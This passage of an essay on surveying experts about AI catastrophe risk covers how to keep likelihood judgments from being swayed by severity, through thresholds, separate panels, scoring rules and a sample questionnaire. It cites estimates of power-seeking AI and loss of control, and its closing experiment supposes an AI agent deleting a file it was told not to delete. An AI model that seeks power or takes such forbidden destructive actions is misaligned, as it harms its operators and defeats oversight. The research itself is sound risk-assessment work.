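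In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith says readers should hold his estimates very lightly, but he thinks they communicate his views better than a phrase like "significant risk" and make disagreements more productive. His estimate for existential catastrophe by 2070 rose from about 5% to more than 10% within roughly a year.

Doubts about the evidence don't automatically favour a lower figure either. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability is only as good as the argument behind it:

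P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose an argument puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion, but the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the probability is 1%. The overall probability is then about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the original figure. An expert who refuses to give an extremely low probability may be allowing for such flaws. Unlike a severity effect, this allowance should be just as large for a harmless event with equally uncertain evidence.

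A reader commenting on the critics' essay objects that if nobody can estimate the risk, the critics can't be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary. The reader adds that a good policy should also work if the risk turns out to be high. The critics put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom, which is a political principle that better forecasts wouldn't settle. A government can't avoid acting on some view of the risk, but it doesn't need an exact probability. The tournament figures show that many informed people don't consider the risk negligible, but they are too fragile to establish that AI should rank above nuclear war.

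### Loss of control and extinction

Public warnings are even harder to compare, because they often concern different outcomes. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (September 2026), Chivers quoted the AI researcher Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The headline is about extinction, but people could permanently lose control of AI without dying out. A reader who treats Christiano's words as a forecast of extinction applies his probability to a different and possibly worse outcome. That reader may then overestimate the expected harm, even though Christiano hasn't confused likelihood with severity.

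Readers can make the same mistake with lists of estimates. Hadshar lists the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for extinction by 2100 beside the philosopher Toby Ord's 10%, but notes that Ord's estimate covers any destruction of humanity's long-term potential by 2120. Ord could agree with the superforecasters about extinction and still give a much higher number.

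## Ways of asking experts that keep the two judgments apart

A good questionnaire can define the outcome precisely, ask about its likelihood and severity separately, and make inflated answers easier to spot. It can't stop an expert from dreading the outcome while estimating its probability. Researchers have used several of the designs below on AI risk, but they have mostly tested them for accuracy or practicality, not for whether they keep experts from confusing likelihood with severity.

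### Fixed thresholds

The simplest way to stop likelihood from changing judgments of severity is for researchers to set the levels of harm themselves and ask experts only for probabilities. For example, they can ask how likely it is that a single AI-caused event will kill more than 1,000, 100,000 or 10 million people by a stated date. A higher death toll can never have a higher probability of being exceeded, so the survey software can flag answers that break this rule for experts to reconsider.

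Thresholds also leave no gaps. In the Delphi study behind *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a $50 billion loss fell between two levels. With thresholds of $10 billion and $100 billion, that loss would exceed the first but not the second.

Surveys should set separate thresholds for deaths and monetary damage. A train crash and a historic financial disaster would both meet the Forecasting Research Institute's threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, so a government can't use its panel's 62% estimate to decide which to prepare for.

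Checking that an expert's probabilities never rise as the death threshold rises catches only large overestimates. Suppose the evidence supports a 2% chance of at least 1,000 deaths and a 0.1% chance of at least 10 million. An expert influenced by dread could raise the second figure to 2%, 20 times too high, and still pass the check. Adding a threshold between the two would make the check stricter, unless dread inflated that answer too.

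The thresholds can also influence answers, as the number of categories can. An expert asked first about 1,000 deaths may start with a high probability and adjust it down for larger tolls, while one asked first about 10 million may start with a tiny probability and adjust it up for smaller ones. Researchers could measure this effect by randomising the order of the thresholds. Neither the Delphi team nor the Forecasting Research Institute appears to have compared fixed thresholds with vaguer wording, so the case for fixed thresholds rests on logic.

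### The event first, then the harm

An expert who estimates the chance of 10 million deaths has to think about severity while judging likelihood. Researchers can sometimes avoid this by defining an event by what physically happens, such as an attack that cuts power to a million people for a day. They first ask for the event's probability, then ask how much harm it would do if it happened.

This order gives severity less chance to affect the likelihood estimate. Asking experts to assume the event happens also makes clear that they should not lower their estimate of the harm because the event is improbable, as the World Economic Forum's "likely impact" wording may lead them to do. Murray and colleagues use a similar separation in their cyber models, where experts estimate the damage from an attack that has already succeeded. The Forecasting Research Institute separates timing from likelihood.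 Its experts gave a 50% chance that the first major harm event would come by 2035, assuming one happens by 2050.

The closest thing to a test of this design is the German survey by Brauner and colleagues. Experts' ratings of how likely harmful developments were tracked their ratings of "risk", but not their ratings of how bad each development would be if it came true. However, the "risk" and "how bad" questions differed in more than whether they assumed the development would come true, and they were not randomly assigned.

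An expert can still guess what the harm question will be, or remember a high probability while answering it. The design also doesn't help with extinction, where the event is itself the harm.

Experts should give the harm as a range, and analysts should convert that range to an average carefully. Suppose an expert gives a median harm of $10 billion and a 5% chance that the harm exceeds $200 billion. If the logarithm of the harm follows a bell curve, the average harm is about $52 billion. Multiplying the event's probability by the median instead of the average would understate expected harm by a factor of about five. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their three-point estimates probably understate total risk when extreme losses are possible, and recommend modelling those losses separately.

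### Separate panels

Researchers can also ask forecasters how likely each outcome is and ask other people how bad it would be. Because nobody gives both numbers, nobody can adjust one to fit the other.

Whether the same people give both judgments matters when analysts average the answers. Suppose one expert gives a harm a 1% probability and a severity of 100, and another gives it 9% and 300. Their expected harms are 1 and 27, which average 14. If separate panels had produced the same average probability (5%) and average severity (200), the expected harm would be 10. The extra 4 units arise because the same expert gave both of the higher answers. They are an error if general gloom about AI led that expert to answer high on both, but not if the expert has good reason to expect more powerful AI.

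Even when one panel estimates likelihood and another rates severity, the forecasters still know that extinction is terrible, so its severity can influence their estimates as much as it would on a single panel. The people rating severity may also guess which outcomes are far-fetched, so researchers should tell them to assume each outcome has happened.

Choosing the members of the probability panel is harder. The Delphi team chose AI specialists because generalist forecasters lack the technical knowledge to tell 24 risks apart, but it acknowledged that forecasters may be better calibrated. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that one kind of specialist isn't enough for biological risks. Biosecurity experts can translate test scores into real-world effects, but judging whether an attack is realistic requires people who know biological weapons and people who work on defences against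 them.

Members of the valuation panel don't need this expertise, because they answer questions about values, such as how many deaths are as bad as a permanent dictatorship. The public has as much standing on these questions as AI researchers do. Nobody appears to have tested whether splitting the panels this way reduces the confusion of likelihood with severity in judgments of AI risk.

### Breaking a risk into steps

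Probabilistic risk assessment breaks a frightening question into several narrower, less frightening ones. For example, Wisakanto and colleagues suggest multiplying the probability that an AI system has a dangerous capability, the probability that someone would then misuse it, and the probability that the misuse would cause harm. An expert who only has to judge whether a criminal could write a certain piece of malware may think less about the hospital it would shut down.

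But bias can enter at every step, and multiplying the steps' probabilities compounds it. If dread makes each of five probabilities 30% too high, their product is about 3.7 times what it should be, whereas a single overall estimate with the same bias would be only 30% too high. One remedy would be to give each step to experts who don't know which disaster it belongs to, though they would then miss connections between the steps.

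Those connections can change the estimate. Suppose AI is equally likely to produce 10 attackers with a 2% success rate or 30 with a 6% rate. If each attacker makes one attempt, the expected number of successes is (10 × 0.02 + 30 × 0.06) / 2 = 1. Multiplying the average number of attackers by the average success rate gives only 0.8. Murray and colleagues say that their models leave out this link between the number of attackers and their success rate.

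Splitting a risk into more steps can also lead experts to picture different mechanisms for different steps, so that the combined estimate describes no coherent scenario. They may also leave out routes to disaster that a broader question would have covered, which lowers the estimate. With many steps, the combined estimate can therefore be too low even if dread has led experts to overestimate the probability of every step.

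Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately push risk estimates upward. Assessors choose a band for how severe a scenario could be before choosing one for its likelihood, so they have the severity in mind when they judge the likelihood. If a team still disagrees after discussion, it keeps the highest estimate to avoid understating the risk.

As a rough illustration, suppose five assessors are unbiased on average, but their independent estimates typically miss by a factor of ten in either direction (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale). Half the time, the highest of the five will be more than 13 times too high. Discussion should narrow the spread, but keeping the maximum still produces a cautious number that readers may take for a best estimate. The tool was at an early stage of user testing, and Wisakanto and colleagues list validation as one of its main challenges.

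To check their method, Murray and colleagues asked a cybersecurity expert to review 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasoning behind them. The expert objected to all three. This suggests that reviewers can spot planted errors about cyberattacks, but the check involved only one reviewer and didn't test for errors that the reviewer might also make.

Conditional trees break a forecast down differently. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each participant estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named earlier events that would change that estimate and that they thought had at least a 10% chance of happening.

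The researchers turned these events into 75 precise questions. One is whether, by 2050, developers will have to spend more than $5 million to disable an AI system that has been seeking power. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their forecast of extinction. On average, the questions due to resolve by 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites.

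Such a tree provides a consistency check, because a forecast should equal the average of what it would become after each possible answer:

P(extinction) = P(extinction if the event happens) × P(event) + P(extinction if it doesn't) × P(no event)

For example, an expert might put the chance of extinction at 5% overall, 15% if a warning event happens and 4% if it doesn't, and the chance of the event at 20%. The last three estimates imply an overall chance of 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 4% = 6.2% rather than 5%, so the expert needs to change at least one of the four numbers.

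This check would not detect dread if it inflated every estimate of extinction in the tree by the same factor, which it could. The greater benefit is that some of the events will either happen or not within a few years, so forecasters will find out whether they judged those events correctly and whether they change their minds as they said they would. But the method is slow and expensive, and the participants were either experts already very concerned about AI or relatively sceptical superforecasters.

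### Protocols for groups of experts

Structured protocols control how experts discuss a question and how researchers combine their answers. Besides the standard Delphi method, there are three well-known ones.

- In IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts answer alone, discuss their answers, answer again, and the researchers average the second answers.
- In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, experts also start alone. A facilitator then helps the group agree on the distribution that an impartial observer would hold after hearing the discussion.
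- In Cooke's method, experts also answer test questions whose answers the researchers know. Those whose ranges are both accurate and narrow get more weight.

Under IDEA, experts give four answers for each quantity, which are the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess and their confidence that the truth lies between the two extremes. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* used these questions because earlier work suggests that they reduce overconfidence, but answering them takes time. One model of ransomware attacks on small businesses had ten factors and five levels of AI capability for each benchmark, so every expert had to make 50 sets of estimates. Murray and colleagues say one risk model can take an expert up to a month of part-time work.

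Discussion can reveal that severity has raised an expert's probability estimate if someone asks what evidence supports a high number. Murray and colleagues bring in superforecasters to question the experts' reasoning for a similar purpose. But discussion can also spread fear among the experts, and averaging their estimates or getting them to agree doesn't remove a bias they all share.

If the test questions are about chip sales, Cooke's method gives more weight to an expert who estimates sales well, even if that expert inflates the probability of a catastrophe. Researchers would do better to ask about past incidents, half of them severe and half mild, matched for how often they occurred. If an expert overestimates the frequency of only the severe ones, researchers can measure that severity effect.

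Experts can draw on decades of incident records when they judge the risk of cyberattacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out that biological risk has no such database, so experts have to reason about attacks that have never happened. It concludes that practice in calibration and structured ways of drawing out disagreement matter more for biological risk.

Language models can also play the role of experts, an approach that *Scalable Delphi* (2026) evaluates. Murray and colleagues gave a model five detailed professional profiles, such as that of a specialist in simulated attacks, and averaged the results. Simulated panels would make it easy to try out a questionnaire, since researchers could vary the stakes across thousands of separate runs. But whether or not the models conflated likelihood with severity, the results would not show whether human experts do.

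### Rewarding accuracy

Forecasting tournaments use scoring rules to encourage honest answers. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) explains that under a strictly proper scoring rule, forecasters expect their best score only if they report what they believe. The Brier score, a common example, penalises a forecaster by the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the probability is p but reports r expects a penalty (r − p)² larger than if they had reported p.

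For rare events, the Brier score gives forecasters almost no reason to be careful. A forecaster who believes 0.1% but reports 1% has exaggerated tenfold, but the expected extra penalty is only 0.000081. If the maximum penalty is $1,000, the exaggeration costs about eight cents on average. Because a scoring rule rewards experts for reporting what they believe, it can discourage deliberate overstatement, but it also rewards them for reporting a belief that dread has already distorted.

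A more basic problem is that many questions about AI catastrophe won't resolve in time to score anyone's forecasts, which is why the 2022 tournament rewarded people for predicting one another's forecasts. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) describe this method, called reciprocal scoring, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. Organisers randomly divide accurate forecasters into teams, and each team predicts another team's median forecast. If the teams can't collude and can't do well by guessing lazily, their best strategy should be to work out the most reasonable answer and assume the other team will do the same.

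*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a test of reciprocal scoring with 1,284 people and ten questions whose answers later became known. Participants scored this way were significantly more accurate than those who were not scored, and not significantly less accurate than those scored against the actual results. However, the set-up was closer to a related method in which a trusted forecast stands in for the truth. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) describes another method that scores forecasts against other forecasts.

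None of these methods would remove a bias that the forecasters share. If dread has tripled everyone's estimate of the probability of extinction, each team will score best by predicting the tripled figure. Asking people to predict others' answers can also confuse readers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* needed a correction because of an error involving such a question. Researchers should therefore collect each person's own probability separately from their prediction of what others will say.

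### Somewhere else to sound the alarm

Asking experts separately what should be done removes one motive for overstating a probability, because an expert can then report a 2% chance of disaster and still recommend expensive precautions.

Researchers can also ask experts for the probability below which they would stop recommending a measure. If a $2 billion precaution would prevent a $200 billion loss, it is worth buying whenever the probability of that loss exceeds 1%. An expert who thinks the probability is 2% can then see that the precaution is justified without inflating the estimate to 10%. If planners want a cautious figure as well, the survey can ask for one and label it clearly.

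But a separate question can't correct a distorted belief. The weather forecasters in the study by Liefgreen and colleagues had a separate column for impact and still chose a higher likelihood row for severe events. Researchers could test whether AI experts use their probabilities to send a message by giving only half of them a place to recommend action. If that half gave lower probabilities, some of the others were probably using theirs that way.

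### Evidence for, evidence against and ignorance

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, published by CSET in May, Lohn (2026) argues that a single probability hides how little anyone knows. He recommends also asking how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and, separately, how strong the evidence is that it will not.

The answers produce three numbers that add up to one: certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N) and ignorance (I). "Belief" is C, the part that the evidence supports. "Plausibility" is C + I, the part that the evidence doesn't rule out. Lohn's example is a die with one side showing a star, two blank sides and three sides that nobody has seen. The Belief that it will land on a star is 1/6, and the Plausibility is 4/6. Based only on the sides already seen, the probability is 1/3.

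Lohn converts the three numbers into a probability with the formula C / (C + N), where C is the Belief in catastrophe and N is the evidence against it. He uses it to show that a sceptic who says 0.1% and a worried expert who says 25% could agree about the evidence for catastrophe, with both holding a Belief of 0.05%. They would disagree about the evidence against it. The sceptic would have strong evidence (N = 49.95%), while the worried expert would have hardly any (N = 0.15%) and be almost entirely ignorant.

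The example also shows a weakness in the formula. The worried expert's 25% is based on only 0.2% of the total, because the formula leaves out the other 99.8%, which represents ignorance. Splitting that 99.8% equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe would give about 50% instead.

Combining experts' judgments requires further choices. Lohn imagines two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If they are ignorant about the rest, their combined Belief is 32% and their Plausibility is 100%. If they instead assign the rest to no catastrophe, one standard combination rule gives a Belief and Plausibility of 4.2%, while another gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn acknowledges that the rules can produce strange and varied results, and that nobody knows whether experts would judge Belief and Plausibility more accurately than probability.

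Asking experts for evidence for and against an outcome could help keep them from confusing likelihood with severity, because it makes them look for reasons instead of imagining the outcome. It also shows where evidence is thin, which is where the asymmetric loss explanation predicts that severity will affect likelihood judgments most. But an expert who dreads an outcome may find the evidence for it more convincing.

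The three numbers are also harder to act on. Suppose an expert gives C = 1%, N = 19% and I = 80% for an event that would cost $100 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion using Belief, $5 billion using Lohn's formula and $81 billion using Plausibility. A government that plans around Plausibility will spend the most on the risks it understands least. Lohn proposes asking his questions in addition to asking for a probability, which seems the best use for them.

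### A model questionnaire

Several of these designs fit into one short questionnaire. This one returns to the example of an attack on the power grid.

*The event: between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2028, a cyberattack in which the attackers use an AI model cuts power to at least one million people in the United States for at least 24 hours. If there are several such attacks, consider only the most harmful.*

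1. What is the strongest evidence that this will happen, and the strongest evidence that it will not? How much of the information you would need do you have?
2. What are the lowest and highest plausible probabilities of the event, and how confident are you that the right figure lies between them? What is your best estimate, averaging over your uncertainty?
3. Assume that the attack has happened. What is the probability that it causes at least 10, 1,000, 100,000 and 1 million deaths? Within each range, what would the average be?
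4. Making the same assumption, what is the probability that it causes financial losses of at least $1 billion, $10 billion, $100 billion and $1 trillion? Within each range, what would the average be? Do not put a price on deaths.
5. Which of three described levels of hacking ability do you expect the best AI models to reach by the end of 2028?
6. Grid operators could halve the probability of the event for $500 million. Should they? Below what probability would you change your answer?

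Experts see the questions about harm only after submitting a probability. They can then revise it, but the software keeps both versions, so researchers can see whether thinking about the harm raised the estimate. A question about AI's hacking ability helps researchers identify experts who expect attacks to be both more likely and worse because they expect better AI.

Suppose an expert puts the probability of the event at 4%, with a plausible range of 0.5% to 15%. The table shows invented answers to the questions about harm. Each contribution is the average multiplied by the difference between that row's probability and the probability in the next row for the same type of harm.

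| Harm of at least | Probability if the attack happens | Average up to the next threshold | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 deaths | 100% | 2 | 1 |
| 10 deaths | 50% | 100 | 45 |
| 1,000 deaths | 5% | 10,000 | 480 |
| 100,000 deaths | 0.2% | 300,000 | 540 |
| 1 million deaths | 0.02% | 2 million | 400 |
| $0 | 100% | $0.3 billion | $0.03 billion |
| $1 billion | 90% | $3 billion | $1.5 billion |
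| $10 billion | 40% | $30 billion | $9.6 billion |
| $100 billion | 8% | $300 billion | $22.5 billion |
| $1 trillion | 0.5% | $2 trillion | $10 billion |

If the attack happens, the expected harm is 1,466 deaths and about $43.6 billion. Multiplying by the 4% probability of the attack gives about 59 expected deaths and $1.7 billion in expected damage over the two years. The attack, if it happens, has a 5% chance of killing at least 1,000 people, so the overall probability of an attack that deadly is 4% × 5%, or 0.2%.

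Adding deaths to financial losses requires a value judgment, which a separate panel should make. If that panel values preventing a death at $10 million, the total harm is about $58.3 billion per attack, or $2.3 billion in expected harm at the expert's 4% probability. Halving that probability would reduce expected harm by about $1.2 billion, so the $500 million measure is worth its cost, and would remain so unless the probability fell below about 1.7%. The expert can therefore recommend the measure without exaggerating the probability.

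The answers about extreme harm still need scrutiny. The two highest death thresholds account for almost two thirds of the expected deaths, though the expert gives only a 0.2% chance of reaching either. If dread had led the expert to double the probabilities for these thresholds, to 0.4% and 0.04%, the expected deaths would have risen by 63%, and the answers would still have passed the consistency check.

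### An experiment on AI experts

Directly measuring whether experts confuse likelihood with severity would require an experiment that varies only how severe the outcome is. Accidents are easier to use in such an experiment than attacks, because attackers choose their targets and may be more likely to attack where they can do more harm.

Suppose a company plans to let an AI agent manage its data storage for 30 days. One server holds an encrypted file that the agent must not delete. Every expert gets the same dossier, which describes the agent, its instructions, the safeguards and the results of earlier trials. Each expert then estimates the probability that the agent will delete the file.

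The researchers tell a random half of the experts that the file is an archive that would cost $10 million to recreate. They tell the other half that it holds the only keys for restarting a regional power grid, and that losing it would cost $10 billion. The dossier explains that the company assigned files to servers at random, and that neither the agent nor the staff can tell what any file contains. The stakes therefore carry no information about the chance of deletion, so any systematic difference between the groups' estimates of that chance is a severity effect.

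This scenario is also easier to test than a forecast of catastrophe. Researchers could run the real agent many times on dummy files and measure how often it deletes them. They could then see which group was closer to the truth, as Harris and colleagues could with their orchard, and pay experts for accuracy.

Two further variations would help to explain any difference:

- **How firm the evidence is.** Some experts would read about 20 earlier trials with one deletion, and others about 2,000 trials with 100 deletions. Both imply a rate of 5%, but asymmetric loss predicts a larger severity effect with 20 trials.
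- **Whether experts can recommend action.** Half would have a separate place to call for a backup. If this removed the effect, deliberate overstatement would be the likeliest explanation. An effect that persisted even when experts were paid for accuracy would point towards distorted beliefs.

The researchers should compare odds, since a rise from 1% to 2% matters more than one from 50% to 51%. Suppose typical answers are 5% for the archive and 7% for the grid keys, so that the higher stakes multiply the odds by 1.43. The stakes differ by a factor of 1,000, so the exponent *a* from the earlier formula is log₁₀(1.43) / 3, or about 0.05. If the same pattern held all the way to extinction, which is a long extrapolation from a lost file, experts would overstate the probability of extinction by a factor of about 1.6 relative to that of a disaster with a million deaths.

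The experiment would need about 273 experts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in Clelland's Ebola experiment (*d* = 0.24). With 272 experts in total, the size of the Delphi study's panel, the chance would be only about 50%. Testing whether firm evidence shrinks the effect would take roughly 2,200 experts, even if firm evidence eliminated the effect entirely. This is difficult but possible, since the AI Impacts survey reached 2,778 researchers. The invitation should not mention severity, because doing so may have affected the weather study's results from the Philippines.

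A second arm of the experiment, with different experts, would test whether probability changes judgments of severity. All would read that losing the grid keys would leave two million people without power for five days, kill 300 and cost $10 billion. They would also read that the agent has a 0.1% chance of deleting the file on any given day. Some would learn that the company will run the agent for one day, and others for 100 days, which raises the total probability of deletion to about 9.5%.

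The experts would then rate how bad the loss would be if it happened, from 0 to 100, and say how many deaths in an ordinary accident would be equally bad. The length of the run is unrelated to the size of the blackout, so the two groups should give the same answers. The instructions should ask them to judge the harm and ignore the shock, because an unexpected loss can feel worse than an expected one.

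Some experts in this arm should read only that the loss would cause "a serious blackout", since a vague description leaves more room for the probability to influence their judgments of severity. Others should read that the probability is higher because the agent is more error-prone, rather than because it will run for longer. If experts reason like the consumers in Kupor and Laurin's studies, who associated high probabilities with powerful causes, the error-prone explanation should produce the larger effect.

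Even if neither arm showed a difference, the researchers could rule out a large severity effect for accidents of this kind. With 546 experts, the margin of error would be about 0.17 standard deviations, so an effect much larger than that would be unlikely to go undetected. This finding would not extend to extinction, because no experiment can change how bad extinction is while keeping the event the same.
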